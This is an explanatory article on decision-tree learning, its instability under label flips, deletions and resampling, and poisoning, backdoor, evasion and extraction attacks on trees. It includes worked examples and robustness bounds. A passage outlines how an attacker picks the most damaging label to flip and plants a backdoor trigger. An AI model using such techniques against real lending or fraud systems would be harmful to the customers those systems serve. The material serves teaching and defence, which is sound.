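# Decision trees: sensitivity to small changes in training data and exposure to attack

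## How is a decision tree learned, and what counts as a small change or an attack?

A decision tree is a model that classifies cases through a series of simple tests. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan might begin with the test "income at most 30", in thousands a year. Applicants who meet this condition go left and the others go right, and either group may then face another test, such as one about existing loans or years in the current job. Each test sits at a node, and the top node is called the root. A test is also called a split because it divides the cases that reach it into groups. Every path ends at a leaf, which carries a label such as "repays" or "defaults". A new applicant follows the tests down from the root and receives the label of the leaf they reach.

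Each leaf is therefore a rule whose conditions are joined by "and", such as "if income is at most 30 and there is more than one existing loan, predict default". Most people can follow such a rule after a short explanation, which is a large part of why trees are popular. A regression tree works the same way but has a number at each leaf, such as the price of a house.

### The learning procedure

A program normally derives the tests from training data, which consists of past cases with their labels. Two classic programs are CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors described in a 1984 book, and C4.5, which Ross Quinlan developed from his earlier program ID3.

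Both start at the root with all the training examples and list the candidate splits. For a numerical feature, the program sorts the values and considers a threshold between each pair of neighbours, so a column with 1,000 different incomes yields 999 candidates. For a categorical feature, such as region, CART considers ways to divide the categories into two groups, while C4.5 by default creates a branch for each category. The program scores every candidate, keeps the best, and divides the examples accordingly. It then repeats the search within each resulting group, using only that group's examples. It stops splitting a group when all its examples have the same label, or when a stopping rule applies: too few examples remain, the tree has reached its maximum depth, or no split improves the score. That group's node becomes a leaf and takes the most common label among its examples.

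Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because it takes whichever split looks best at the moment and never checks whether a slightly worse first split would have led to a better tree. People use greedy procedures because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every problem as the data grow.

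The score measures how mixed the classes are in a group of examples. CART uses Gini impurity. If a share p of the group belongs to one class and 1 − p to the other, the Gini impurity is

2p(1 − p).

The Gini impurity of a group is the probability of mislabelling a randomly drawn member if its label is chosen at random according to the class proportions in the group. It is 0 when the group contains a single class and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two classes are equally common. The score of a split is its weighted impurity, which is the average impurity of the groups it creates, weighted by group size.

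If six of ten past borrowers repaid and four defaulted, the impurity before any split is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Suppose the test "income at most 30" sends four borrowers left, three of them defaulters, and six right, one of them a defaulter. The left group has impurity 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 and the right group 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.278, so the weighted impurity is 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.317. A second test, "more than one existing loan", produces two groups of five, with three defaulters in one and one in the other. Its weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.40, so the income test is the better split. The difference between the best split and the runner-up, here about 0.083, is called the split margin, and a narrow margin is one source of instability.

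C4.5 uses entropy instead. For two classes, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and ranges from 0 to 1 bit. It gives the same ranking for the ten borrowers, with a weighted average of about 0.71 for the income test and 0.85 for the test on existing loans. C4.5 also corrects for the number of branches, because the uncorrected reduction in entropy tends to be larger for features with many distinct values.

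A tree that grows until every leaf is pure usually learns some chance patterns in the training data along with the real one. This is overfitting, and the standard remedy is pruning, in which the program grows a large tree and then cuts back branches that contribute too little to accuracy. CART adds a penalty for each leaf to the tree's error on the training data and keeps the subtree with the lowest total. It sets the size of the penalty by checking the results on examples held out of training.

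### Forests, boosted trees and where they are in use

Even a well-pruned tree is seldom the most accurate model available, so practitioners who want accuracy combine many trees. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and combines the predictions. A random forest also limits each split to a random subset of the features, which keeps one or two strong features from dominating every tree. The trees are trained independently and vote on the label. Boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their contributions to make the final prediction. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known boosting programs.

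In a 2025 newsletter, the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that banks in its workshops mainly use models built from decision trees for credit scoring and fraud detection, though it warned against generalising from a small sample. According to the ECB's annex on the 13 workshops, the credit models support human decisions, except for some small retail loans that are processed automatically, and the fraud models raise alerts in real time. The banks do not let these models keep learning after deployment. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, gives engineering reasons for choosing XGBoost: it handles missing values and trains quickly on standard processors.

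Trees have become less competitive on accuracy. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, write that boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tables for two decades, but that the best tabular foundation models now rank well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks, TabArena and BeyondArena. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the remaining labels without further training. Qu and colleagues have their own product in this field, but other evidence also supports the trend.

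Which models do best depends on the table. Purucker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models matched or beat the older methods on most kinds of table with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks stayed ahead on larger tables and on grouped data, where the model has to predict for a group, such as a hospital, that was absent from training. Four of the authors work for a company that builds foundation models, so they had no obvious interest in finding those limits. A later model has narrowed the gap, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned neural networks, not trees, lead on large and grouped data. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, ran models at their default settings on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant family, but they tested an older foundation model and could run it on only 1,815 of the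 datasets.

Boosted trees are no longer the best default for tables, at least for tables of moderate size. They still need little compute and are competitive on some hard data, and banks still use them. We also learn little about single trees from comparing boosted trees with other methods. Forests usually outperform single trees, but people keep using single trees because they can read them.

### Small changes to the training data

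"A small change" can mean several things, and the results of one study may not carry over to another that changed the data differently. In the earlier example of ten borrowers, the only repayer in the low-income group earned 28. Flipping this borrower's label to "defaulted" would lower the weighted impurity of the income test from 0.317 to 0.167. Deleting the borrower would lower it to 0.185. Altering a feature value, by recording the income as 31, would move the borrower to the other side of the test and lower the impurity to 0.171.

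Flipping a row's label changes the class counts but not the candidate thresholds. Deleting the row or altering one of its feature values can also add or remove thresholds, because the program places them between the values in the data.

Resampling the whole set is a much bigger disturbance. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws as many examples as the original set contains, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples then appear several times and others never. With n examples, the chance that a given one is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as n grows. A bootstrap sample of 1,000 rows therefore leaves out about 370 of the original rows. If trees trained on two such samples differ, that is only weak evidence about what a single wrong label would do.

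Structural instability means that a small change in the training data changes the tests in the tree or their order. Predictive instability means that such a change alters the labels the tree gives to new cases. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other.

If a table contains both yearly income and monthly salary, which carry almost the same information, a small change in the data may lead the program to put the salary test at the root instead of the income test. Anyone who reads the tree will see a different explanation, but nearly every applicant will get the same label as before. A small change can also affect a leaf that holds three defaulters and two repayers, where changing one defaulter's label reverses the majority. If the tests all stay the same, only that leaf's label changes in the printed tree, but every future applicant who reaches the leaf gets the opposite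 answer. The second case is the one that harms a bank's customers, though the first may be worse for an auditor who wants to know what drives the decisions.

### Attacks

An attacker who falsifies a training label makes the same edit as a clerk who mistypes one, but the attacker can look for the row where it does the most damage, while the clerk's error falls on a row by chance. Average results under random noise can therefore make a tree look safer than it is.

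The usual names for attacks come from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It groups the goals under availability, integrity and privacy. Availability attacks stop the system from being useful, integrity attacks make it give the wrong answers the attacker wants, and privacy attacks reveal information about the training data or the model. The table below lists the attacks that matter most for trees.

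| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker wants | NIST heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training data | Lower accuracy in general | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | A wrong prediction for one or a few chosen cases | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data, and later the input | An error whenever a planted pattern appears | Integrity |
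| Evasion | The input to a finished model | A wrong prediction for that input | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Query access to a finished model | Details of the model, or a working copy | Privacy |

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the learned model errs as the attacker wants. This can take little access. In an early availability attack, from 2008, researchers composed spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail (NIST, 2025). A filter that learned from these messages began to block real mail, which leads people to switch the filter off. Targeted poisoning is less noticeable, because the attacker wants to change one result, such as whether a particular applicant gets a loan, and keep everything else looking normal. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a requested sum that ends in 37, and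 the model works normally until an application with that pattern arrives. Backdoors normally require the attacker to alter both the training data and the later input.

What a poisoning attacker can do depends heavily on whether they control the labels. Label flipping, which replaces correct labels with wrong ones, is the simplest form of poisoning, although NIST notes that it may take a large share of bad labels to degrade a model's overall performance. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can add examples but someone else labels them. Malware detection works this way in practice, since anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects samples, and antivirus tools then label it.

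In evasion, the attacker changes the input to a finished tree and leaves the training data alone. For example, an applicant with an income of 30 who reports 31 goes right at the first test, where the true income would have sent the application left. In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs to the model and works out its contents from the outputs. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy attack, along with membership inference, in which the attacker tries to learn whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Instability can help an attacker only if the attack affects training. Evasion and extraction act on a finished tree, so they would work even if the learning procedure produced the same tree from every resample.

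Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker has little or none and can at most send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between; for instance, they may know the model but not its training data. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to measure the worst case, and real attackers often work with less knowledge. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation method.

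An attacker can sometimes gain gray-box access to a decision tree without effort. If a bank publishes its tree so that customers can understand a refusal, anyone who reads it learns the exact thresholds, which are enough for an evasion attack.

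## Why can one changed example produce a different tree?

Honest errors and deliberate attacks on training data both change a tree's tests by changing which split the learning procedure chooses as best at a node. The classic account of this problem comes from Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces, and he listed CART as unstable. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) described the cause in a related method, which picks a few variables for a linear formula. The variables compete for inclusion, so a small change in the data can change which ones are picked. Candidate splits compete in the same way at every node of a tree.

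### One split wins outright

The split with the best score is chosen, however small its lead. Among the ten borrowers in the earlier example, the income test became the root because it scored 0.317, compared with 0.40 for the test on existing loans. It would also have become the root if the other test had scored 0.318. The finished tree would look the same, so a reader could not tell from it that another test had come close.

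If two splits tie exactly, the data give no reason to prefer either. *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) states the usual greedy rule for regression trees and breaks such ties arbitrarily. A program might choose between the tied splits by column order or at random.

If the best split at a node scores only slightly higher than the runner-up, changing one label can reverse their order. The algorithm then splits the node on the runner-up instead, and the feature it used before may no longer appear in the tree.

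### Why close contests are common

Tests on overlapping features, such as yearly income and monthly salary, sort applicants into similar groups and therefore get similar scores.

The ranking of correlated features can be almost arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained XGBoost models with 50 random seeds on 20 artificial features in four groups of five, and ranked the features by their influence on each model's predictions. When features in the same group had a correlation of 0.9, the order of two of them reversed in 48 per cent of the pairs of seeds, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. For features from different groups, the order reversed in less than 2 per cent. This experiment concerned importance rankings in boosted trees, but single trees show a similar pattern at the root. On breast cancer data in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), the most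 common root feature appeared in 39 per cent of the trees and the next in 22 per cent.

The losing feature may not appear in the tree at all. Coadou (2022) warns in *Boosted decision trees* that the program may never pick a variable that is slightly worse than another. This effect, called masking, can lead a reader to conclude that a useful feature is irrelevant. In the original CART book, *Classification and Regression Trees*, Breiman, Friedman and colleagues (1984) offered a partial remedy called surrogate splits, which are tests on other features that divide the cases in nearly the same way as the winning test. Loh (2014) points out in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* that surrogate splits help to detect masking.

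The choice of score also affects how often ties occur. Suppose a node holds four plus cases and four minus cases. One split puts three plus and one minus in one group, and one plus and three minus in the other. Another split puts two plus and four minus in one group, and the remaining two plus in the other. Both splits misclassify two of the eight cases, so they tie if the program scores them by counting errors. Gini impurity favors the second split, scoring it 0.333 against 0.375 for the first, because one of its groups is pure. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) credits the 1984 book with the requirement behind this result, which is that the impurity curve must have no straight stretches. The requirement reduces ties and instability, but it cannot produce a clear winner between two features that sort the cases in nearly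 the same way.

Close contests come largely from the data. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) replaced trees with the most stable kinds of model available and found that this helped on at most half of its benchmark. The study attributes much of the remaining instability to noise, small samples and large Rashomon sets. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best one's. The study presents this as evidence rather than proof, because an untested learner might do better.

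### One flipped label in ten cases

If the test at one node changes, the nodes below it receive different groups of examples, and the best splits for those groups may be different too.

| Cases | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | plus |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | plus |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 0 | minus |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | minus |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | minus |

Splitting on A puts five plus cases and one minus case on one side, which has a Gini impurity of 0.278. The four cases on the other side are all minus, so their impurity is 0. The weighted impurity is 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.167. Splitting on B produces two groups of five, each with four cases of one label and one of the other, so the weighted impurity is 0.32. A has the lower weighted impurity, so it becomes the root, with a split margin of 0.153.

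If case 5 changes from plus to minus, the group with A=1 has four plus and two minus cases, and the score for A rises to 0.267. The group with B=0 is then entirely minus, and the score for B falls to 0.16. B now has the lower score, so it becomes the root.

If the program stops after one split, the original tree predicts plus whenever A=1 and the new tree predicts plus whenever B=1. Changing one label therefore changes the predictions for three of the ten cases (5, 9 and 10), because A and B differ there.

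The fully grown trees are much closer in their predictions. The original tree tests A first, then tests B if A=1. The new tree tests B first, then tests A if B=1. Both predict plus when A and B are both 1, and minus whenever A=0. They can differ only when A=1 and B=0. The new tree predicts minus there, but the original reaches a leaf with cases 5 and 10, one plus and one minus, so its label depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program chooses minus, the two trees give every possible case the same label despite having different roots.

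A tree's structure can change without changing its predictions, as in the fully grown trees above. They are an exception to the common view, stated by Tixier, Rossi and colleagues (2018) in *Perturb and Combine to Identify Influential Spreaders in Real-World Networks*, that adding or removing a few observations changes a tree's structure "and thus the predictions". *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), reviewing earlier experiments, also reports that a different impurity function can change a tree's structure considerably while hardly improving its accuracy. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), ordinary trees varied much more in the features they used than trees built to represent a whole forest, but the predictions of both kinds were about equally stable.

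Growing the full tree does not always restore the old predictions, however. Flipping case 9 to plus also makes B the root. Every new case with A=0 and B=1 then gets the label plus instead of minus, because case 9 was the only example of that combination. Flipping any of the other eight labels leaves A at the root. A random labelling error would therefore change the root one time in five, while an attacker who could see the data would choose case 5 or case 9 to be sure of changing it.

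Deleting examples one at a time gives a way to measure predictive instability. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, start from the formula

(1/n) Σ (f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x))²

where f(x) is the prediction for a case x and f₋ᵢ(x) is the prediction after someone removes training example i and trains the model again. The sum runs over all n examples. If the labels are 0 and 1, each term is 1 when the label changes and 0 when it stays the same, so the formula gives the share of deletions that change the label of x.

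For a new case with A=1 and B=0, the one-split tree predicts plus. Deleting case 9 makes B the root and changes the prediction to minus. Deleting case 5 leaves A and B exactly tied at 0.178, and deleting any other case has no effect. The instability for this new case is therefore 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how the program breaks the tie. For a new case where A and B are equal, the instability is 0. Instability can vary between applicants within the same tree, so an average over all applicants can hide a few whose result depends on a single training case.

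### How large a lead is safe?

How far can one flipped label move a score? Suppose a node holds n examples and a split puts m of them in one group, r of which are plus. That group contributes

(m/n) × 2 × (r/m) × (1 − r/m) = (2/n) × r(m − r)/m

to the weighted Gini impurity. If a minus example in the group becomes plus, r rises by one and the term r(m − r)/m changes by (m − 2r − 1)/m. Because r was between 0 and m − 1, this change lies between −(m − 1)/m and (m − 1)/m, so its size is always less than 1. A flip from plus to minus is the same step in reverse. Each example belongs to only one group of a given split, which means that one label flip moves the weighted Gini impurity of any split by less than 2/n.

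At worst, the flip worsens the best split's score and improves its rival's. With k flips, each score moves by less than 2k/n, so the gap between them shrinks by less than 4k/n. If the split margin is above 4k/n, the best split therefore stays the best after any k flips, even if an attacker chooses them.

In the ten-case example, 4/n is 0.4, far above the margin of 0.153, so the bound does not guarantee that the root will stay the same after even one flip. Flipping case 5 shifted the gap by 0.26 in B's favor because it lowered A's score and raised B's. Case 5 was one of the plus cases that made the A=1 group purer, and it was the only plus case in the B=0 group. But the bound is a worst case, and most flips in this example did not change the root.

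Suppose a root has 1,000 examples and a split margin of 0.02. Five flips reduce the margin by less than 4 × 5/1,000 = 0.02, so they cannot change the root. In a node of 31 examples with the same margin, the limit for one flip is 4/31 ≈ 0.129, more than six times the margin, so one flip may be enough to change the split. If every split halves its examples, the tree reaches nodes of about this size five splits below the root.

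| Splits above the node | Examples in the node | Limit on how far one flip can move the gap (4/n) | Flips that cannot overturn a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.129 | 0 |

Margins in real trees differ from node to node, so the table shows only the effect of size. If the tests higher in the tree stay the same, a flipped example passes through only one node at each level and doesn't affect nodes off that path. The root is the hardest node in the table to change, but a change there can alter everything below it. A node with 31 examples is easier to change, and the change affects only the few applicants who reach that node.

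With numerical features, the runner-up is often the next threshold for the same feature. If one example lies between two thresholds, their scores differ by less than 2/n, so the exact cut-off can never have a safe lead. The choice of feature can still be safe. If the best income test beats the best test on every other feature by more than 4k/n, then k flips cannot remove income from the node, although they might move the cut-off from 30 to 31. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) also treats the choice of feature separately from the choice of cut-off in its measure of split stability.

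Deletions affect the choice of split less than flips do. Apart from a rescaling that affects all splits equally, deleting an example either lowers a split's impurity or leaves it unchanged. Because a deletion can't make one split worse while improving another, a margin above 2k/n is enough to keep the chosen split the same after k deletions.

More data help when the number of errors stays fixed. If one split is truly the best, its lead approaches a fixed positive value as the sample grows, while 4k/n shrinks towards zero. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, k grows with n. With 1 per cent wrong, 4k/n is 0.04 whether the table has 1,000 rows or a million. A bank with a larger table is therefore safer from a few mistyped labels, but the bound does not improve if the same process mislabels one case in a hundred.

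### Comparison with a smooth fit

Regularised logistic regression responds to a changed label differently. The model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The fitting program looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all examples plus a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, there is exactly one best set of weights, and flipping the label of an example x moves it by a distance of at most

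‖x‖/(λn)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the example's list of feature values. One flip changes the slope of the average loss by ‖x‖/n, and the penalty makes the curve steep enough that the minimum cannot move further than this. With two features coded as +1 and −1, a λ of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the limit is about 0.014.

Logistic regression fitted to the ten cases, with the same coding, the same λ and no constant term, gives weights of 1.14 for A and 0.73 for B. Flipping case 5 swaps the two weights. For a case with A=1 and B=0, the probability of plus then falls from 0.60 to 0.40. In the one-split tree, the share of plus examples in the leaf that such a case reaches falls from five in six to zero. The tree stops using A, while logistic regression still uses both features.

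Logistic regression is not steadier in every respect. If the bank turns probabilities into labels with a cut-off of 0.5, the labels still change for every case where A and B differ, as in the one-split tree. Any flip also moves the regression's weights at least slightly. A tree's tests usually stay exactly the same, though they occasionally change completely. Here, eight of the ten possible flips leave the root of the tree unchanged.

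Breiman analysed this kind of jump in linear regression, where he could calculate its effects. Subset selection, one of the methods he studied, keeps some variables and drops the rest. In a simplified case, coefficients above a cut-off keep their full value and those below it become zero. Ridge regression, which uses the same kind of penalty as the logistic model above, shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor. Breiman calculated how much accuracy each method loses when the size of the model must be chosen from limited data. With a separate test set as large as the training set, the loss grew with the cube root of the number of variables for subset selection but stayed bounded for ridge regression.

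He also simulated 60 cases with 30 variables, left out one case at a time, and selected a six-variable formula each time. The 60 formulas fitted the training data about equally well, but their errors relative to the true relationship varied about ten times as widely as their training errors. Models that fit the training data almost equally well can therefore differ considerably in quality, and leaving out a single case may change which one is selected.

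These calculations and simulations did not involve trees. Breiman's evidence that trees are unstable was indirect. In his bagging experiments, combining trees from resampled data reduced the error, as his theory predicted for an unstable method. At the time he knew of no stable version of CART and was still investigating whether a single tree could be made more stable.

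## How unstable are learned trees in practice?

Breiman's evidence was indirect, but researchers can measure instability directly by training a tree, changing the training data, training a second tree and comparing the two. The result depends on how much they change the data and what they compare.

### Measuring the difference between two trees

The simplest measure is the share of test cases whose label changes after retraining. If T is the original tree, T′ is the retrained tree and x₁ to x_N are the test cases, the share is

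(1/N) Σ [T(xⱼ) ≠ T′(xⱼ)]

where the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. In the ten-case example, flipping the label of case 5 changed three of the one-split tree's ten predictions, so the share is 3/10, or 0.3. Flipping case 9 also gives 0.3 and the other eight flips give 0, so the average for a random flip is 0.06.

The choice of test cases also affects the answer. In 1995, Turney, in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, defined stability as the expected agreement between two models that a program learns from separate samples of the same source:

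stability = E[P(T₁(x) = T₂(x))]

To estimate it, he splits the data at random into two halves, trains a model on each half, compares the two models' labels on many random cases, and repeats this with new splits. With 10,000 random cases, the estimated agreement between two given trees has a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

Turney prefers to draw x uniformly from all possible combinations of feature values, not from the data, because correlated features can hide a difference between trees. For example, a tree that tests yearly income and one that tests monthly salary agree on nearly all real applicants, but on only half of the uniform cases if each test divides those cases in half. Similarly, the one-split trees on A and B agree on seven of the ten actual cases but on only two of the four possible combinations of A and B. Real cases are the right choice for a bank that wants to know how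 many customers would get a different answer. Uniform cases are better for checking whether the two trees use the same rule, though they include impossible applicants with a high yearly income and a low monthly salary.

Later work did not always keep this distinction. *Improving Stability of Decision Trees*, by Last, Maimon and Minkov, attributes the definition to Turney but measures agreement on a random sample of the original data. Two studies that cite Turney can therefore get different figures for the same pair of trees.

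Agreement does not measure differences in the trees' form. If ties go to minus, it is 1 for the two fully grown trees in the ten-case example, even though their roots differ. Turney considered this insensitivity to form an advantage, because a measure that counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other would treat logically equivalent trees as different and could not compare trees with neural networks.

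An auditor who reads the tree may still care about its form. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Survival Trees*, compare structures through the groups of cases that the leaves contain. Let nₖ be the number of cases in leaf k of one tree, nₗ the number in leaf l of the other, and nₖₗ the number in both. The similarity of the trees is

(1/2n) Σ nₖₗ² (1/nₖ + 1/nₗ)

summed over all pairs of leaves. It is the probability that two cases drawn from the same leaf of one tree also share a leaf in the other, averaged over both directions. For the one-split trees on A and B it is 0.59. For the fully grown trees it is 0.805, even though their predictions can be identical. But this measure ignores the order of the tests. Two trees that use A and B to form the same four groups have a similarity of 1 whichever feature comes first.

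The deletion formula in the previous section gave the instability of one prediction. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, average such values over a test set. When each prediction is a single label, their measure is

(1/N) Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ [T(xⱼ) ≠ T₋ᵢ(xⱼ)]

where T₋ᵢ is the tree trained without example i. They also report the highest value for any one test case. For the one-split tree, the average over the ten cases is 0.03 and the highest value is 0.1, if the program keeps A when deleting case 5 produces a tie.

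### What the studies found

Turney became interested in stability while using trees to find the causes of low yield in a manufacturing process. The engineers who read the resulting rules had good reason to think the causes were fairly constant, so they lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, even when Turney could show that the trees predicted well. His paper gives a method for measuring this instability but reports no measurements.

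Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, studied changes in tree structure, which they thought earlier research had neglected in favour of changes in predictions. They defined the relative sensitivity of two splits as the smallest change in the data that may make the better split the worse one. Measured in label flips, this is one for splits A and B in the ten-case example. For the root with 1,000 examples and a split margin of 0.02, it is at least six, because the earlier bound rules out a reversal after five flips.

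Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, write that instability makes accuracy estimates vary widely and makes knowledge taken from the tree less reliable. They studied C4.5 in active learning, where a program chooses which cases people should label next, so an early change in the model can also change the data that later models learn from. Query-by-bagging, which chooses cases using the disagreements among trees trained on resamples, produced the most stable and accurate trees of the methods they compared. Replacing C4.5's usual split score with one called DKM also improved both stability and accuracy.

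All of these programs build trees greedily. Bertsimas and colleagues tested whether a less short-sighted search would be more stable, using survival trees, which predict the time until an event such as death. Their method starts from a random tree and revisits each node, changing, adding or deleting a split whenever this improves the whole tree. It repeats the search from several random trees and keeps the best result. They compared it with two greedy programs, rpart and ctree, on 1,000 artificial datasets, each generated from a known tree with six features.

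Each program trained two trees on samples of equal size with no rows in common, and the similarity of the pair was measured on 20,000 cases. This is a much larger change than a few wrong labels. With more than 1,000 training examples, the optimised trees were the most similar to each other. With small samples, ctree was the most stable, but mainly because it built smaller trees. At 100 examples, 33.1 per cent of its trees had fewer than two splits, compared with 26.5 per cent of the optimised trees. Trees trained on 100 or 200 examples were more similar to each other than trees trained on 500, although they were less accurate.

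The data came from known trees, which helps to explain the results for large samples. With 10,000 training examples and little missing follow-up, an average case shared its leaf with 91 per cent of its true group in the optimised trees, 79 per cent in rpart's and 50 per cent in ctree's. Two trees that are both close to the true grouping must resemble each other. Real data may not come from a tree, so this advantage may be smaller in practice. Bertsimas and colleagues also added random noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1 to training features that ranged from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all three programs, so the optimised search was about as sensitive to noise as the greedy ones.

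Edelhertz and colleagues report more recent figures for single trees. The table shows the share of retrained trees that labelled a test case differently from the original tree.

| Data | Change to the training data | Average over test cases | Highest for one test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death, from interviews with relatives | 1 of 6,115 rows deleted | 0.002 | 0.158 |
| Home-equity loans | 1,000 of 7,844 rows deleted | 0.041 | 0.590 |
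| Repeat offending (COMPAS) | Bootstrap resample | 0.091 | 0.620 |
| Artificial data with few points near the class boundary | 25 of 204 rows deleted | 0.275 | 0.960 |

The last three rows are for small trees found by searching for the best tree overall, so greedy choices are not the only source of instability. The artificial data were meant to allow many almost equally good trees, so their high figure shows how unstable trees can become, not how unstable they usually are.

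The average in the first row is low partly because deleting one training example is a small change; on the same data, bootstrap resampling raised it to 0.317. A few of the 1,726 test cases were less stable than the average suggests. For one of them, 79 of the 500 deletions changed the predicted cause of death. The single tree was still about as stable as logistic regression, which had an average of 0.001 and a highest value of 0.210. Boosted trees were much less stable, with an average of 0.159. A single tree is therefore not always less stable than a smooth model, at least when only one training example is deleted.

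### Many trees that fit almost equally well

When a program searches for the tree with the lowest error, a small change in the data can only make a close competitor win. These competitors belong to the Rashomon set, which in symbols is

{T : L(T) ≤ L* + ε}

Here L(T) is the share of training examples that tree T misclassifies, L* is the lowest such share for any tree of the chosen kind, and ε is the tolerance. For the ten cases, the one-split tree on A misclassifies only case 10, and the one-split tree on B misclassifies cases 5 and 9. With a tolerance of 0.1, both trees are in the set. If someone flips the label of case 5, the tree on A makes two errors and the tree on B makes one, so the tree on B now has the lower training error.

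Flipping one label changes each tree's error count by one, so k flips can narrow the gap between two trees by at most 2k errors. Any tree that is best after k flips must have been in the original Rashomon set with a tolerance of 2k/n. For k deletions, a tolerance of k/n is enough. According to a related theorem by Xin and colleagues (2022), cited by Edelhertz and colleagues, the Rashomon set after removing a group of examples lies inside a Rashomon set for the full data with a larger tolerance. If that larger set contains only one tree, the best tree stays the same. This reasoning does not cover CART or C4.5, because these greedy algorithms may choose a tree outside the set.

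Many different trees can fit the same training data perfectly. In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that classified all its training examples correctly. The data had five yes/no features, which allow 32 possible cases, and the trees learned from 20 of them. Among trees with 13 tests, an average of about 5,069 fitted the training examples perfectly, but only about 67 of these also classified the other 12 cases correctly.

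Building every tree quickly becomes impossible, because the number grows roughly as dᶜ for d possible tests and c nodes. Twenty tests and seven nodes give more than a billion trees. Xin and colleagues found a way to list the whole Rashomon set for sparse trees, which have few leaves. Such searches are feasible because they can reject many trees at once. Suppose the limit is 100 errors and the finished leaves of a partly built tree already make 101. No choice of tests for the unfinished part can remove those errors, so the program can discard every tree that begins this way. The computation required still grows quickly with the number of features, which is why Edelhertz and colleagues could not use the cause-of-death data.

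They used SORTeD, a 2025 program that builds on this earlier work, to list the Rashomon sets for three other datasets, then counted how many of the trees gave different predictions on the test cases.

| Data | Trees in the set | Distinct sets of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 5,497 | 347 |
| Repeat offending (COMPAS) | 3,660 | 340 |
| Artificial data | 6,573 | 1,373 |

On the loan data, each distinct set of predictions came from about 16 trees on average, so many competing trees differ only in form. The total number of trees means little by itself because Edelhertz and colleagues capped the sets of trees at about 5,000. In Murphy and Pazzani's data, 72 different trees with eight tests each classify all 32 possible cases correctly, so they all make the same predictions.

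Bertsimas and colleagues applied the optimised search and ctree to records of heart patients. Both trees split first on body mass index, the optimised tree at 25.031 and ctree at 24.117. For overweight patients, the optimised tree then tested for diabetes, while ctree tested for smoking. Their scores for fit were close, at 0.0486 and 0.0467, but a doctor who read the order of the tests as a ranking of risk factors would draw different conclusions from them.

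### Are trees with more leaves more stable?

Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019), in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression*, argue that if a tree has v leaves, deleting one training example changes the loss on a new case by at most 1/v on average. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so with two classes it changes exactly when the label changes. A tree with 50 leaves would then change at most 2 per cent of its labels on average, and larger trees would tend to be more stable.

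Each training example lies in exactly one leaf, so the proof assumes that deleting an example can affect only new cases that reach the same leaf. This requires the tree's tests to stay the same. But in the ten-case example, deleting case 9, which lies in the leaf for A=0, makes B the root and changes the predictions for cases 5 and 10, which lie in the leaf for A=1. The proof therefore does not cover structural instability.

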